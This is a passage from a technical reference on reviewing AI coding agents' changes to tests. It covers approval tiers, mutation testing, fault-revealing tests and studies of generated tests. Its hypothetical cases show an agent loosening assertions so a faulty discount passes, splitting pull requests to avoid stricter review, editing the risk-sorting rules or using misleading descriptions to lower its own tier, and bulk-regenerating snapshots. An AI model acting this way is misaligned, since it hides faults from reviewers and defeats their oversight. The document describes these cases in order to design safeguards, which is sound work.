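The researchers also analysed pull requests on GitHub. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% by early 2026. But in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's therefore depends on whether that developer counts as independent.

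Mirage does not let authors approve their own high-risk changes, while the Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. Mirage's rule is safer for test changes because a developer who told an agent to make the tests pass has a reason to accept a test that now passes.

### A procedure for sorting test changes

Four factors are enough to sort most test changes: the kind of change, what the tested code does, whether the same pull request also changes program code, and whether the change weakens an existing check. The procedure and tiers below are this reference's own synthesis of the cases above, and nobody has tested them.

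The kind of change usually settles whether it weakens an existing check.

| Kind of change | Does it weaken an existing check? |
|---|---|
| New test | No, provided that all the existing tests still run |
| Edited test | Yes, unless the edit only adds checks or alters the layout |
| Deleted or skipped test | Yes, unless the same pull request removes the code it tested |
| Changed fixture, snapshot or test setting | Yes, unless someone can show that every affected test checks as much as before |

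If the answer is unclear, the team should treat it as yes. A changed expected value counts as a yes even when the new value is correct, because the test file does not contain the reason for the change.

Whoever or whatever does the sorting then answers three questions:

- Does the change weaken an existing check?
- Does program code change in the same pull request?
- Does the tested code handle payments, access control or safety?

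The number of yes answers gives the tier.

| Tier | Yes answers | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No person before the merge; automatic checks must pass, and a person reviews a sample afterwards |
| 2 | 1 | One person who did not instruct the agent |
| 3 | 2 | Someone responsible for the tested code who did not instruct the agent |
| 4 | 3 | The tier 3 approver and a second person who did not instruct the agent |

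It matters whether the agent also changed program code, because an agent that changes both the program and its tests can introduce a fault and then alter a test to accept it. An agent that changes only tests adds no new fault to the program, though it can still remove protection against later ones. Agents often edit existing tests alongside the program, so requiring two approvers each time would quickly exhaust a team. Tier 3 therefore requires one approver, who should be someone likely to know the rule the test checks.

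Tier 1 goes against the advice in *AI-driven Software Development* that people should review AI-generated tests. The argument for it is that people tend to notice a wrong new test in ordinary code, because it fails when someone corrects the program. A weakened test gives no such signal. A team that cannot accept the risk can start at tier 2.

Giving each question equal weight is a simplification. A maker of medical devices might put every change to a safety test in tier 4, and an online shop might add code that handles personal data to its list of sensitive code. The tiers cover only the test change. If the program change in the same pull request needs stricter approval under another rule, that rule applies to the whole pull request.

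### Five invented changes

The online shop could sort five changes from its agents like this:

| Change | Weakens a check? | Program code changes? | Payments, access control or safety? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a test that a date formatter turns 2026-03-09 into "9 March 2026" | No | No | No | 1 |
| Removes the newsletter banner and its test | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Redesigns the help pages and regenerates 40 snapshots | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
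| Skips a refund test while the payment provider's test server is down | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Adds the loyalty discount and changes 108 to 103 in the kettle test | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

The date test can be merged without a person's approval. If the agent had confused the day with the month, the test would enforce the wrong format until someone noticed, but the shop would keep every check it already had.

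Skipping the refund test adds one line, so a rule based on size would probably let it through. Here the change goes to the payments team, who can judge whether the shop can safely run without that check and for how long. The change to the kettle test needs two approvals, including one from someone responsible for pricing, who should know that a customer outside the loyalty scheme still owes £108.

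### How sorting goes wrong

A change can carry the wrong label. Suppose an agent adds a refund test to a Python file that already has one with the same name:

```python
def test_refund_limit():            # existing test
    assert refund(paid=100, requested=500) == "refused"

def test_refund_limit():            # added by the agent
    assert refund(paid=100, requested=50) == "accepted"
```

Suppose an AI adds a test with the same name as an existing test in the same file, and the existing test checks that a shop can't refund £500 on a £100 payment. Python keeps only the later definition, so the existing test no longer runs and the shop loses that check. The diff contains only added lines, so a classifier that looks for deleted lines will label the change as a new test. Renaming a test can also stop it from running, because pytest by default runs only functions whose names begin with "test".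 Counting the tests that run before and after the change exposes both problems. In the refund example, the count stays the same when it should rise by one.

The location of the code can also be misleading. A test of a date formatter in a folder of general utilities belongs in a higher tier if the shop uses the formatter to calculate when a payment is overdue. A list of sensitive folders, like Mirage's, works only if someone updates it when the code's uses change.

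A classifier that scores risk will miss some cases too. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 50 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, that setting flags 1,000 changes, including 30 of the 50. The other 20 are among the 9,000 it does not flag. The score may do worse on weakened tests, because Meta optimised it mainly to predict production incidents, and a weakened test rarely causes one by itself.

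Splitting a change can also lower its tier. If a team required human approval only for changes of more than 200 lines, an agent could submit 300 lines as two pull requests of 150. The tiers above have no size limit, but an agent can still separate the test change from the program change. It might first loosen the kettle test to accept any total above zero, and describe this as making the test less brittle. That pull request is in tier 3 because it changes no program code. The agent could then add the faulty loyalty discount in a second pull request, which changes no tests and passes them all, so neither pull request reaches tier 4. An agent may do this without intending to evade review, since developers often ask for small pull requests. To limit the problem, a team can assign a tier to all the pull requests from one task as if they were a single change.

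Bristowe's objection to tiny changes also applies here. He argues that if a 40,000-line change is split into 4,000 ten-line changes, a reviewer can read each one and still not know whether the whole is right.

An agent that can edit the sorting rules can lower the tier of its own changes, for example by removing the pricing folder from the list of sensitive code. Mirage therefore treats its classification script as high-risk, so a person must approve any change to it. If an AI model does the sorting and reads the pull request's description, which the agent usually writes, the agent may be able to get a lower tier without editing the rules, by calling a loosened assertion "clean-up".

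## Evidence to require for a new test

A new test that weakens no existing check falls into the lower tiers, where at most one reviewer reads it before the merge. Much of the evidence that the test is sound therefore has to come from automatic checks. The table lists six, roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most. The last applies only to bug fixes.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
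|---|---|---|
| The test builds | Its code is valid and everything it refers to exists | Whether it works when run |
| It passes | It agrees with the program as it stands | Whether the program is right |
| It passes in repeated runs | It is probably not badly flaky | Rare failures, and failures that need other conditions |
| It covers something new | It reaches code that no other test runs | Whether it checks the result |
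| It detects a planted fault that other tests miss | Its assertions respond to at least one mistake | Whether the expected value is right |
| It fails on the old code and passes on the new | It can tell the bug from the fix | Whether the fix is right |

### Building and passing

The first four checks come from TestGen-LLM, a tool Meta built to extend the tests its engineers had written for Instagram and Facebook. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda et al., 2024) describes how the tool used a language model to propose new tests, then discarded any that did not build, did not pass all five runs, or added no line coverage. Engineers reviewed only the remaining tests.

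In a trial on two Instagram products, the tool produced at least one test that built for 75% of test classes (groups of related tests), at least one that also passed reliably for 57%, and at least one that also raised coverage for 25%, according to the body of the paper. The abstract describes these percentages as shares of the generated tests, which fits the later results less well. When Meta deployed the tool, only about 4% of some 32,500 attempts produced a test that passed every filter. Newer models probably produce fewer failed attempts than those of 2023, but a team that adopts these filters should still expect to discard many.

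Engineers accepted 73% of the tool's recommendations. The paper's counts add up to 196 accepted tests out of 339 submitted, or 58%, so the 73% figure appears to leave out tests that nobody reviewed or that Meta withdrew.

Before that, Meta had sent eight changes through normal code review as a first trial. The reviewers wanted proof that each test added something. One change contained four tests that differed only superficially, and the tool had checked only that the group as a whole improved coverage. The reviewers also wanted full coverage details for every file, compared with the figures before the change. The tool had given only a list of the files in which coverage rose.

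Both requests make sense for any agent's pull request. In the next trial, 17 generated tests covered 1,460 new lines. A reviewer who saw only the pull request's total would not have known that one test accounted for 1,326 of those lines and that the median test added 2.5.

One of TestGen-LLM's filters had a serious drawback. It discarded every generated test that failed, including any that had found a real fault in the program, because the tool could not distinguish those from tests with wrong assertions.

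### Repeated runs

If runs are independent, a flaky test that fails 10% of the time will pass five in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. To catch such a test with at least 95% probability, a team needs at least 29 runs, which reduce the chance that it passes every time to 4.7%.

| The test fails in | Chance that it passes five runs | Runs needed to catch it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 3% | 5 |
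| 10% of runs | 59% | 29 |
| 1% of runs | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% of runs | 99.5% | 2,995 |

Even the last row matters in a large project. If 1,000 tests each fail independently 0.1% of the time, at least one fails in 63% of runs, and developers soon learn to ignore failures.

Running every new test 2,995 times is impractical. A reasonable compromise is five runs for most tests and thirty or more for those that use random numbers, the clock, the network or files on disk. The conditions should also vary, because the arithmetic holds only for independent runs. Thirty runs on one machine in one afternoon won't expose a test that fails only after midnight, or only when another test has run first.

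### Coverage of the changed lines

Total coverage barely moves when an agent adds 20 lines to a large program, so it is more useful to measure how many of those 20 lines the tests run with and without the agent's new tests. If the existing tests run 12 of the lines and the new tests bring the number to 17, coverage of the change rises from 60% to 85%.

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for real pull requests in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*. They began with 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Of the 4,387 that changed program code, just under half also changed tests. They then took merged pull requests that changed both, in projects they could build, and ran each project's tests with and without the agent's test changes. The agents' tests raised coverage of the new lines in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python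 ones.

These percentages represent 23 of 64 pull requests in Java and 136 of 605 in Python, far fewer than 4,882. The Java result is also better than it looks, because in 42.2% of cases, apparently 27 of the 64, the existing tests already ran every new line and coverage could not rise. Agents' tests raised it in 23 of the remaining 37, or 62%. The same explanation covers few of the Python cases, since existing tests already ran every new line in only about 8% of them. In most of the Python pull requests without a gain, the agent had added tests, but they didn't reach more of its own code. The researchers did not establish why.

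Error handling had the weakest test coverage in both languages. Tests missed 81.0% of the new Python lines in blocks that deal with errors, such as a failed connection. The figure for Java was 86.0%, though from only 43 lines. A reviewer who has a coverage report for the change should look at the error-handling lines first.

Coverage can't reveal a missing assertion, and TestGen-LLM produced an example. When asked to test a half-finished function, the model left a note about where an assertion should go instead of writing one. The test built, passed and raised coverage, and it reached an engineer, who rejected it.

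### Planted faults

Mutation testing can expose a missing assertion. Suppose the online shop has corrected its loyalty discount, so that only members get the further £5 off:

```python
def total(price, member):
    if price > 100:
        price = price * 0.9     # 10% off
    if member:
        price = price - 5       # loyalty discount
    if price < 0:
        price = 0               # never below zero
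    return price
```

An existing test checks that a non-member pays £108 for the £120 kettle. An agent adds a test that a member pays £103. A mutation tool then makes six small changes to the program, one at a time, and runs both tests on each version.

| Mutant | Existing test (expects 108) | New test (expects 103) |
|---|---|---|
| `0.9` becomes `0.8` | Gets 96: detected | Gets 91: detected |
| `if member` becomes `if not member` | Gets 103: detected | Gets 108: detected |
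| `- 5` becomes `+ 5` | Gets 108: missed | Gets 113: detected |
| `> 100` becomes `>= 100` | Missed | Missed |
| `price = 0` becomes `price = 1` | Missed | Missed |
| `< 0` becomes `<= 0` | Missed | Missed |

The last mutant sets the price to zero when the price is already zero. This doesn't change the program's behavior, so no test can detect it. Such a change is called an *equivalent mutant* and is excluded from the *mutation score*, which is the number of detected mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones. The new test raises the score from 2 out of 5 (40%) to 3 out of 5 (60%).

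A third test could check that a non-member with a £100 order pays the full £100. It would detect the fourth mutant, which charges £90, and raise the score to 80%. But the test runs only lines that the other two tests already run, so TestGen-LLM's coverage filter would discard it.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a second tool, ACH, which starts from a written concern such as a past privacy fault. A language model plants a similar fault in the program, creating a "mutant". If the existing tests all still pass, the model tries to write a test that passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. ACH produced 4,660 mutants that it judged to behave differently from the original, and 571 tests that caught mutants the existing tests had missed. A rule that new tests must add line coverage would have discarded 277 of those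 tests, or 49%. Tests that TestGen-LLM wrote to raise coverage caught only about 2% of the mutants, compared with 12% for ACH's tests.

No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so in practice a mutation score is slightly uncertain. Foster and colleagues checked 381 of ACH's mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent. Their language model detected only 47% of these. That rose to 96% once ACH discarded mutants that differed from the original only in their comments. In many of those mutants, the only change was an added comment marking a bug.

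Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of the ACH tests they reviewed, although the rate was 56% in one team and 90% in the other. Reviewers in an earlier trial of 30 tests had been working out the added coverage by hand and asked for it in the summary. They also said seeing the planted fault helped them understand a test. An agent's pull request can easily include this information. A reviewer learns more about a test from a line such as "fails if `- 5` becomes `+ 5`" than from a percentage.

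A mutation score measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the current program, whether or not that program is correct. If the shop's code wrongly gives everyone the £5 discount, a test that requires £103 from non-members will still detect plenty of mutants. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the research, likewise reports that coverage and mutation scores are informative where the code is reasonably assumed correct, but less reliable for finding bugs already in it.

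### Tests for bug fixes

When an agent fixes a bug, it should add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The check takes two runs, one with the new test copied into the program as it was before the fix. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, give names to the four possible outcomes:

| On the faulty code | On the fixed code | Name |
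|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| Passes | Passes | Weak |
| Fails | Fails | Invalid |

A new test is evidence for the fix only if it reveals the original fault. Someone should also read the failure message from the old code, because a test that calls a function introduced by the fix will fail on the old code regardless of what it checks.

Models can be good at this task. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests that a model generated at the time of a fix detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 17.2% for the projects' existing tests. The comparison favors the model, because developers had written the existing tests for general purposes, and bugs that such tests catch tend not to last long enough to need a fix. Still, the result suggests that a team can reasonably require a fault-revealing test with every bug fix.

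The check can't show that the fix is right. Suppose members complain that they are not getting their £5 off, and the agent responds by taking £5 off every order. Its new test expects a member to pay £103 for the kettle. The test fails on the old code, which charges £108, and passes on the new code. The change passes the check, but every non-member now pays £5 too little.

Meta has since reversed the check to look for faults in proposed changes. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes hardening tests, which pass when written and guard against later faults, from catching tests, which are meant to fail on a faulty change. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system that generates tests that pass before a change and fail after it. One version first prompts a model to describe what the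 change is for and how an attempt at it might go wrong.

A failure of this kind may reflect a change the developer intended, as when the shop raises its discount and the total changes. The system therefore uses rules and language models to filter the failures, and this filtering cut the human review load by about 70%. In autumn 2025 the researchers asked 41 engineers whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took an engineer a few minutes. Failing tests can therefore be well worth a person's time, at least for changes that Meta had already picked out as risky.

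### When one agent writes the program and the test

A passing test is weak evidence that a program is correct if the same agent wrote both. If the program and the test contain the same mistake, such as charging non-members £103, the test can pass the first five checks in the table.

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often generated tests confirm a fault in this way. They took 145 merged pull requests from three large Python projects and planted faults that the existing tests did not detect. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, only the faulty version and asked for tests of the changed lines. They then ran every test on both the faulty and the original code.

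Between 8.4% and 16.9% of the tests, depending on the project, required the faulty behavior, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the planted fault. In one case, the fault made an ordinary function call fail with an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error.

The usual filters worsen the balance between tests that reveal a fault and tests that enforce it, because a pipeline that keeps only passing tests discards every test that reveals the fault. By the paper's counts, between 11% and 29% of the tests that passed on the faulty code enforced the fault. These rates apply only to code that contains a fault, so the share among all of an agent's tests should be much lower, but a team doesn't know in advance which changes are faulty.

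After the later changes in each project's history, 83% to 91% of these tests still enforced the faulty behavior, mostly because nobody had rewritten the code they tested. Using a more capable model may not solve the problem. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that reasoning models tended to write more tests that confirm a bug when given buggy code, and that on average only 2.98% of the tests written from such code exposed the bug.

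Two simple habits follow from the results of Charoosaei and colleagues. A reviewer should check a new test more carefully if it requires an error, since 37% to 57% of the fault-enforcing tests did so, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. An agent should also report the tests it dropped or rewrote because they failed. In this experiment, 11% to 14% of the tests that still failed after several repair attempts had found the planted fault. A reviewer would have to read about eight failing tests to find one of these, which is too many for routine changes but may be worthwhile for changes that affect payments.

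### Separating the tester from the builder

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose a more thorough remedy. They would not count the builder's own tests as evidence for release. A second agent, the verifier, starts with a fresh context: it has not seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The work then goes as follows:

1. A person approves a *Verification Contract*, a list of what someone must demonstrate before release and by what means. It also records questions that the specification leaves open.
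2. The verifier writes tests from the specification and the program's public interface, before it sees the code. Nobody may alter these tests afterwards.
3. The verifier reads the code and adds tests, for example to catch mutants that survived the first set.
4. The builder never sees the tests, so it can't shape the program to pass them. If one fails, the builder receives only the input, the result and the rule that the program broke.
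5. A person reads a report on each requirement, including what the verifier could not check, and decides whether to release.

In the shop's case, the verifier would read that members get a further £5 off and write a test to check that a non-member pays £108 for the kettle. The builder would then learn that its program had charged £103.

Sion and April tested part of this scheme on three small Python services with 46 planted faults, repeating each trial five times. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults. A verifier that used the same model in a fresh context caught 90.6% with tests written from the specification alone, and 95.4% once it had also read the code. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on one, and they did equally well on the other 34. For example, one service had to recognise a retried payment as the same payment even if the user had logged in again.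 The builder had programmed this correctly but never tested it, so its tests could not detect a planted fault that broke this behaviour.

The study did not test the most important case, in which the builder puts the same misreading into both program and test. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a correct program every time, so the experiment could not show whether a verifier would catch such a misreading. The verifiers also received the specification directly, so nobody has tested the contract or the final report. GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, did no better than the builder's own tests. With only one pair of models, that result may reflect ability at this task more than a lack of benefit from using models from different companies.

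When the verifier's tests served as an automatic gate, they blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 trials, mainly because the experiment's own software could not run some of the tests. After the researchers fixed that problem, the gate still blocked 8 of 15. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a release. If 1% of tests are wrong, a set of 70 has about an even chance of containing at least one. A person therefore has to settle disputes between the builder and the verifier.

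Tests written from a specification can also miss faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined faults in programs written by language models. The tests detected at most about 30% of the faults, even with explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger them.

A date formatter probably doesn't need a full second agent. For payments, access control and safety, a team can at least have a fresh session write the tests from the specification before anyone shows it the code. For every new test, the pull request should state where the expected value came from, next to the results of the automatic checks. The team also needs to store those results. For the member's kettle, the note might read "£103: pricing rules, 10% off above £100, then £5 off for members". A reviewer can compare that with the shop's rules in under a minute. If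 the agent can only say that the program returned 103, the test is not yet evidence that the price is right.

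## Evidence to require for an edited, deleted or skipped test

When a test fails after a change to the program, either the test is out of date or the program is wrong. An agent that edits, deletes or skips the test is treating it as out of date, and the approver needs evidence that it is.

A green CI run can't supply that evidence, because it shows only that the edited tests agree with the edited program, and both may be wrong. If the agent deleted or skipped a test, CI doesn't check the program against it at all.

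### Running the old tests on the new program

The most useful evidence costs one extra test run. A developer or a CI job combines the agent's version of the program with the tests from before the agent's work:

1. Open the pull request in a separate copy of the repository.
2. Restore the earlier version of every test file, fixture, snapshot and test setting, including any that the agent deleted.
3. Run the tests and save the list of failures with their messages.
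4. Attach the list to the pull request, next to the results for the edited tests.

Shang and colleagues used nearly the same combination to build their benchmark of test changes. For each historical change, they applied everything except the edits to test files, then ran the old tests. They kept changes to build configuration, but an approval check should also restore the old test settings, because settings can switch tests off. If the old tests won't start without the new settings, a person has to review those settings separately.

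Each test that the agent touched then gives one of three results:

| Old test on the new program | What it suggests | What the approver still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at an assertion | The program's behaviour has changed | A requirement that calls for the new behaviour |
| Can't build or start, for instance because a function has a new name | Nothing yet about behaviour | The result of the old test with only that name changed |
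| Passes | The agent didn't need this edit to get a green run | A comparison of the faults that the old and edited tests detect |

Edits like those in the last row are common in ordinary projects. Shang and colleagues started from 6,169 commits that changed both the program and its tests, and excluded about 5,600 after running them. In roughly half of the excluded commits, the test changes made no measurable difference to test results or coverage, which the researchers attributed to reorganised tests, comments and style. But removing an assertion from a passing test would also leave results and coverage unchanged, so a pass at this stage doesn't show that the edit is acceptable.

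### A worked example: the missing discount

Leaving the loyalty scheme aside, the online shop's code might add up a basket like this:

```python
def order_total(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9     # 10% off
    return total
```

One test checks it. Three items at £40 come to £120, and 10% off leaves £108:

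```python
def test_three_items():
    assert order_total([40, 40, 40]) == 108
```

An agent told to simplify the pricing code deletes the two lines that apply the discount. The test expects 108 but now gets 120, so it fails. The agent could make the test and CI pass by changing 108 to 120, or by replacing the assertion with one that requires only a total greater than zero.

The old test fails on the new program whichever edit the agent made, and the failure message shows a result of 120 instead of the required 108. The reviewer can now ask whether the shop has ended its discount, rather than asking about the code.

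Mutation testing adds a second kind of evidence. Both versions of the test have to run on the same program, here the old one, because the old test already fails on the new program. The table shows ten faults, planted one at a time.

| Planted fault | Total for the three items | Old test (`== 108`) | Loosened test (`> 0`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from 1 instead of 0 | 108.90 | Detected | Missed |
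| Subtracts each price | −120 | Detected | Detected |
| Multiplies the prices instead of adding them | 0 | Detected | Detected |
| Keeps only the last price | 40 | Detected | Missed |
| Gives the discount at exactly £100 too | 108 | Missed | Missed |
| Gives the discount only above £101 | 108 | Missed | Missed |
| Gives the discount below £100 instead of above | 120 | Detected | Missed |
| Divides by 0.9 | 133.33 | Detected | Missed |
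| Takes 20% off | 96 | Detected | Missed |
| Returns nothing | None | Detected | Detected |

The old test detects 8 of the 10 faults, and the loosened test detects 3. This drop would justify rejecting the loosened test even if the shop had ended its discount, because a test of the new rule could require 120.

The comparison doesn't work for the edit from 108 to 120. The edited test fails on the old program before anyone plants a fault, so its failures there don't show whether it detects planted faults. On the new program, only five of the ten faults affect lines that the agent left in place, and the test detects all five. A report that scored each version of the test on its own version of the program would show a rise from 80% to 100%, even though the change took away the customers' discount. Mutation scores from different programs aren't comparable, so a pull request shouldn't present them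 as comparable.

### A reason that someone can check

A test run can't show whether the shop ended its discount, so the pull request has to give a written reason that points to a decision outside the code. A usable reason would be "120: the shop ended the 10% discount on 1 October, see the pricing rules". "Updated the test to match the new behaviour" only describes the edit. A task description or code comment that the agent wrote along with the edit isn't good enough either, because it may contain the same mistake.

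In its guide to reviewing AI-generated code, GitHub advises reviewers to watch for tests that an AI tool deleted or skipped instead of fixing. The guide includes a sample prompt for asking the tool why it deleted a failing test and what it could have done instead. The alternatives it suggests may well be useful, but its explanation is weaker evidence because a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong edit as well as for a right one.

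The stated purpose of a change is sometimes enough to cast doubt on a new expected value. Becker and colleagues, who built Meta's system for generating tests that expose faults in proposed changes, treat any specific change in behaviour as suspicious if the purpose was to remove unused code or to refactor (reorganise code without altering what it does). They are also suspicious when a change that should only add something, such as logging, alters existing behaviour. The shop's agent was simplifying code, so the total should not have changed, and an approver could send the change back without opening the pricing rules.

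### What it costs to judge a failing test

Judging whether the test or the program is wrong takes someone's time, and Meta's system gives some idea of how much. Engineers confirmed only eight of the 41 suspected faults that Becker and colleagues put to them (one passage in the paper counts seven). At five minutes each, the 33 unconfirmed alarms would have taken under three hours in total, which is little time to spend to prevent four serious failures.

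Meta asked the question in a way that took engineers little effort to answer. The message described the change in behaviour, for instance that an expression used to be true and is now false, and asked whether the engineer expected that. It contained no test code, and engineers needed to read the test only if the change surprised them. It also helped that the message arrived while the author still had the change in mind. Becker and colleagues say that some questions take far longer to answer, such as whether a few items in a large data structure should now come in a different order.

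A team can word its approval requests in the same way. For the failure of the old discount test, it could ask, "An order of three £40 items used to cost £108. After this change it costs £120. Is that intended?" Someone who knows the shop's prices can answer without reading any Python.

To decide which failures to ask about, Meta's engineers examined 600 failing tests by hand in October and November 2025. Two people did this at first, and later four, who checked one another's assessments. Many of the failure patterns they learned to discard came from the generated tests themselves, such as a faulty mock of another part of the system or a requirement that data appear in a particular order.

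Tests that a team has long relied on should have fewer such defects, so when one fails, the chance of a real fault is probably higher than one in five, though nobody has measured this. The engineers who received the messages had written or reviewed the changes themselves, and they may have failed to recognise real faults behind some of the 33 unconfirmed alarms.

### Deleted tests

For a deletion, the pull request must show either that the behaviour is gone or that another test checks it.

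If a change removes a behaviour, the old test will fail because it calls code that no longer exists. That failure is expected, and the approver needs to see the decision to drop the feature. It also helps to search for the same behaviour elsewhere in the code. If the agent moved a discount calculation into a new file under a new name, for example, the test should have moved with it.

If the agent claims that another test checks the behaviour, naming a similar test isn't enough. Suppose the shop also has the kettle test, with its single £120 item, and the agent deletes the three-item test as a duplicate. Both tests require the same figure and run the same lines of `order_total`, so coverage doesn't change. But the kettle test detects only seven of the ten planted faults. It misses the fault that charges customers for only the last item in their basket, because the total is still correct when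 the basket has one item. After the deletion, that fault would get through.

The evidence for a deletion should therefore include a list of the planted faults that only the deleted test detects. An empty list supports the deletion, at least for the kinds of fault that the tool plants. The same comparison works when an agent combines several tests into one.

### Skipped tests

A skipped test is still in the file, so anyone can remove the skip marker and run it. If the test passes, there is no reason to skip it. If it fails, the error message may show whether the cause is a fault in the program or something outside it, such as a payment provider's server being down.

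If the skip is justified, the pull request should name an owner and the date on which it ends. AM Digital's *Playwright Test Automation Guidelines*, one company's rules for a tool that tests web pages in a browser, require a comment above every such marker to justify its use. This is a sensible minimum, but a comment never expires. In Python, a developer can build the date into the marker:

```python
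@pytest.mark.skipif(
    date.today() < date(2026, 11, 2),
    reason="Provider's test server is down. Owner: Priya, payments",
)
def test_refund_limit():
    assert refund(paid=100, requested=500) == "refused"
```

Pytest skips this test until 2 November and runs it again from that day. If the server is still down, the test fails and Priya has to decide what to do. She should get a reminder a few days earlier so that the failure doesn't hold up whoever opens a pull request that morning.

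A marker on one test can cause others to be skipped. When a test is marked `test.only`, Playwright runs it and ignores the others, so AM Digital forbids developers to merge that marker into the main branch. An agent might add it while working on one failing test and leave it in. The diff would show one changed line, but the number of tests run would fall sharply.

### Tests that should have changed

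Stale tests still pass on the new program, so running them doesn't expose them, and agents are poor at finding them too. In Shang and colleagues' benchmark, the agents' average F1 score was about 36% for stale tests, compared with 59.9% for tests that failed after a change and 52.9% for places that needed a new test. On average, the agents found 42.2% of the stale tests, even though every agent had been told in its prompt that passing tests were not enough if they checked the changed behaviour only weakly.

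The agents found it easier to edit stale tests than to find them. Shang and colleagues also scored the agents' edits by whether the tests ran, whether they covered the same code as the developer's version, and how closely their text matched that version. The average score was 72.7% for failing tests, 65.0% for stale ones and 60.7% for new ones.

The agents also changed tests that the developers had not changed. When the developer had changed a single test, the agents changed or added about 3.6 on average. In a real project, a reviewer would have to consider each extra edit.

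The benchmark has two limits that matter for approval. The prompt stated that the program was already up to date and forbade any change to it, so the agents never had to decide whether the program was wrong. The benchmark also excludes commits with fewer than five changed lines of test code, so it would not include an edit like the one from 108 to 120.

A team can look for stale tests by listing every test that calls the changed code. A simple program that did this found 59.1% of the stale tests, more than any of the agents did. But across 314 tasks it also flagged over 39,000 tests that the developers had not changed, or about 125 per task. That is too many for a person to review, though an agent could start from such a list.

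A check that takes less work is to require, for each intended change in behaviour, at least one test that passes on the new program and fails on the old one. *TestEvo-Bench* makes a similar distinction: it requires a generated test to pass on the new version, then classifies separately whether the test captures the new behaviour. If the shop really does end its discount and its only test requires a total above zero, that test passes on both versions, so running it on the old program would show that no test checks the new price.

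### Regenerated snapshots and screenshots

Nobody wants to write a separate reason for each of several hundred snapshots, so testing tools let developers accept the new output in bulk.

Jest, a testing tool for JavaScript, has a command that regenerates every failing snapshot at once. Jest's *Snapshot Testing* warns developers to fix any unintended fault before running it. An interactive mode lets the developer update or skip failing snapshots one at a time. Neither mode ensures that a person decides, because an agent can run the bulk command itself. In CI, Jest writes no snapshots unless the team explicitly tells it to. A person's approval then comes only in code review, and Jest's documentation advises teams to review snapshots as they would any other code.

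According to Playwright's *Visual comparisons*, which describes an early version of the tool, the first test run saves reference screenshots (snapshots), later runs compare against them, and a command-line option replaces them. A later change to the documentation, mirrored in GitLink's *docs*, lists four settings for this option: update all snapshots, only the changed ones, only the missing ones, or none. Without the option, Playwright creates any missing snapshots. An agent could therefore delete an old snapshot and run the tests, and Playwright would save the current output as the new snapshot without an update command. A team can prevent this in CI by setting the option to "none".

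Playwright can also keep expected values in the test's source code. By default, it writes new values to a separate patch file, but it can instead put merge conflict markers in the source or overwrite the old values. The patch file suits an approval step best because the test keeps using the old values until someone applies the patch.

Another kind of snapshot records a page's accessible structure, the labels and roles that screen readers use. Playwright lets these snapshots contain a pattern in place of exact text. An agent could replace "Total: £108" with a pattern that matches any amount, and the test would then pass even if the total were wrong.

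In some projects, a bot updates the snapshots. *UI tests*, a guide from the open-source mapping project JupyterGIS, tells contributors to start the bot by writing "please update snapshots" in the pull request. This makes sense because screenshots vary with the graphics hardware, operating system and display scaling, so contributors' own machines would produce inconsistent images. But a comment requesting new images can't count as approval of them.

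A fault usually becomes the expected output through bulk acceptance, because accepting everything takes one command and most of the differences are intended. Argos' *Playwright Visual Regression Testing in CI* gives the example of a button padding change that alters 60 screenshots, and says that approvals become rubber stamps when someone has to review 40 changed images in a pull request. Argos sells a tool for this problem, but Jest, which is free, also warns against regenerating snapshots instead of finding out why the tests failed. Neither gives figures for how often this happens.

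A better method is to state the expected difference before regenerating the snapshots, then have a script remove it from the review. Suppose the shop renames "Help centre" to "Support" on 40 pages. The script makes that replacement in the 40 old snapshots and compares them with the regenerated ones. If 39 match exactly and one page has also lost its phone number, the reviewer has one page to examine instead of 40. For screenshots, software can group images that changed in the same way, so the reviewer checks one from each group and every image that fits no group.

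Jest can also limit regeneration to tests whose names match a pattern, so a change to the help pages needn't regenerate the checkout's snapshots. Descriptive names make errors visible in the diff. In Jest's own example, a snapshot that should be empty, according to its name, contains the words "Alan Turing", so a reviewer can see at once that something is wrong.

### Tools that repair interface tests

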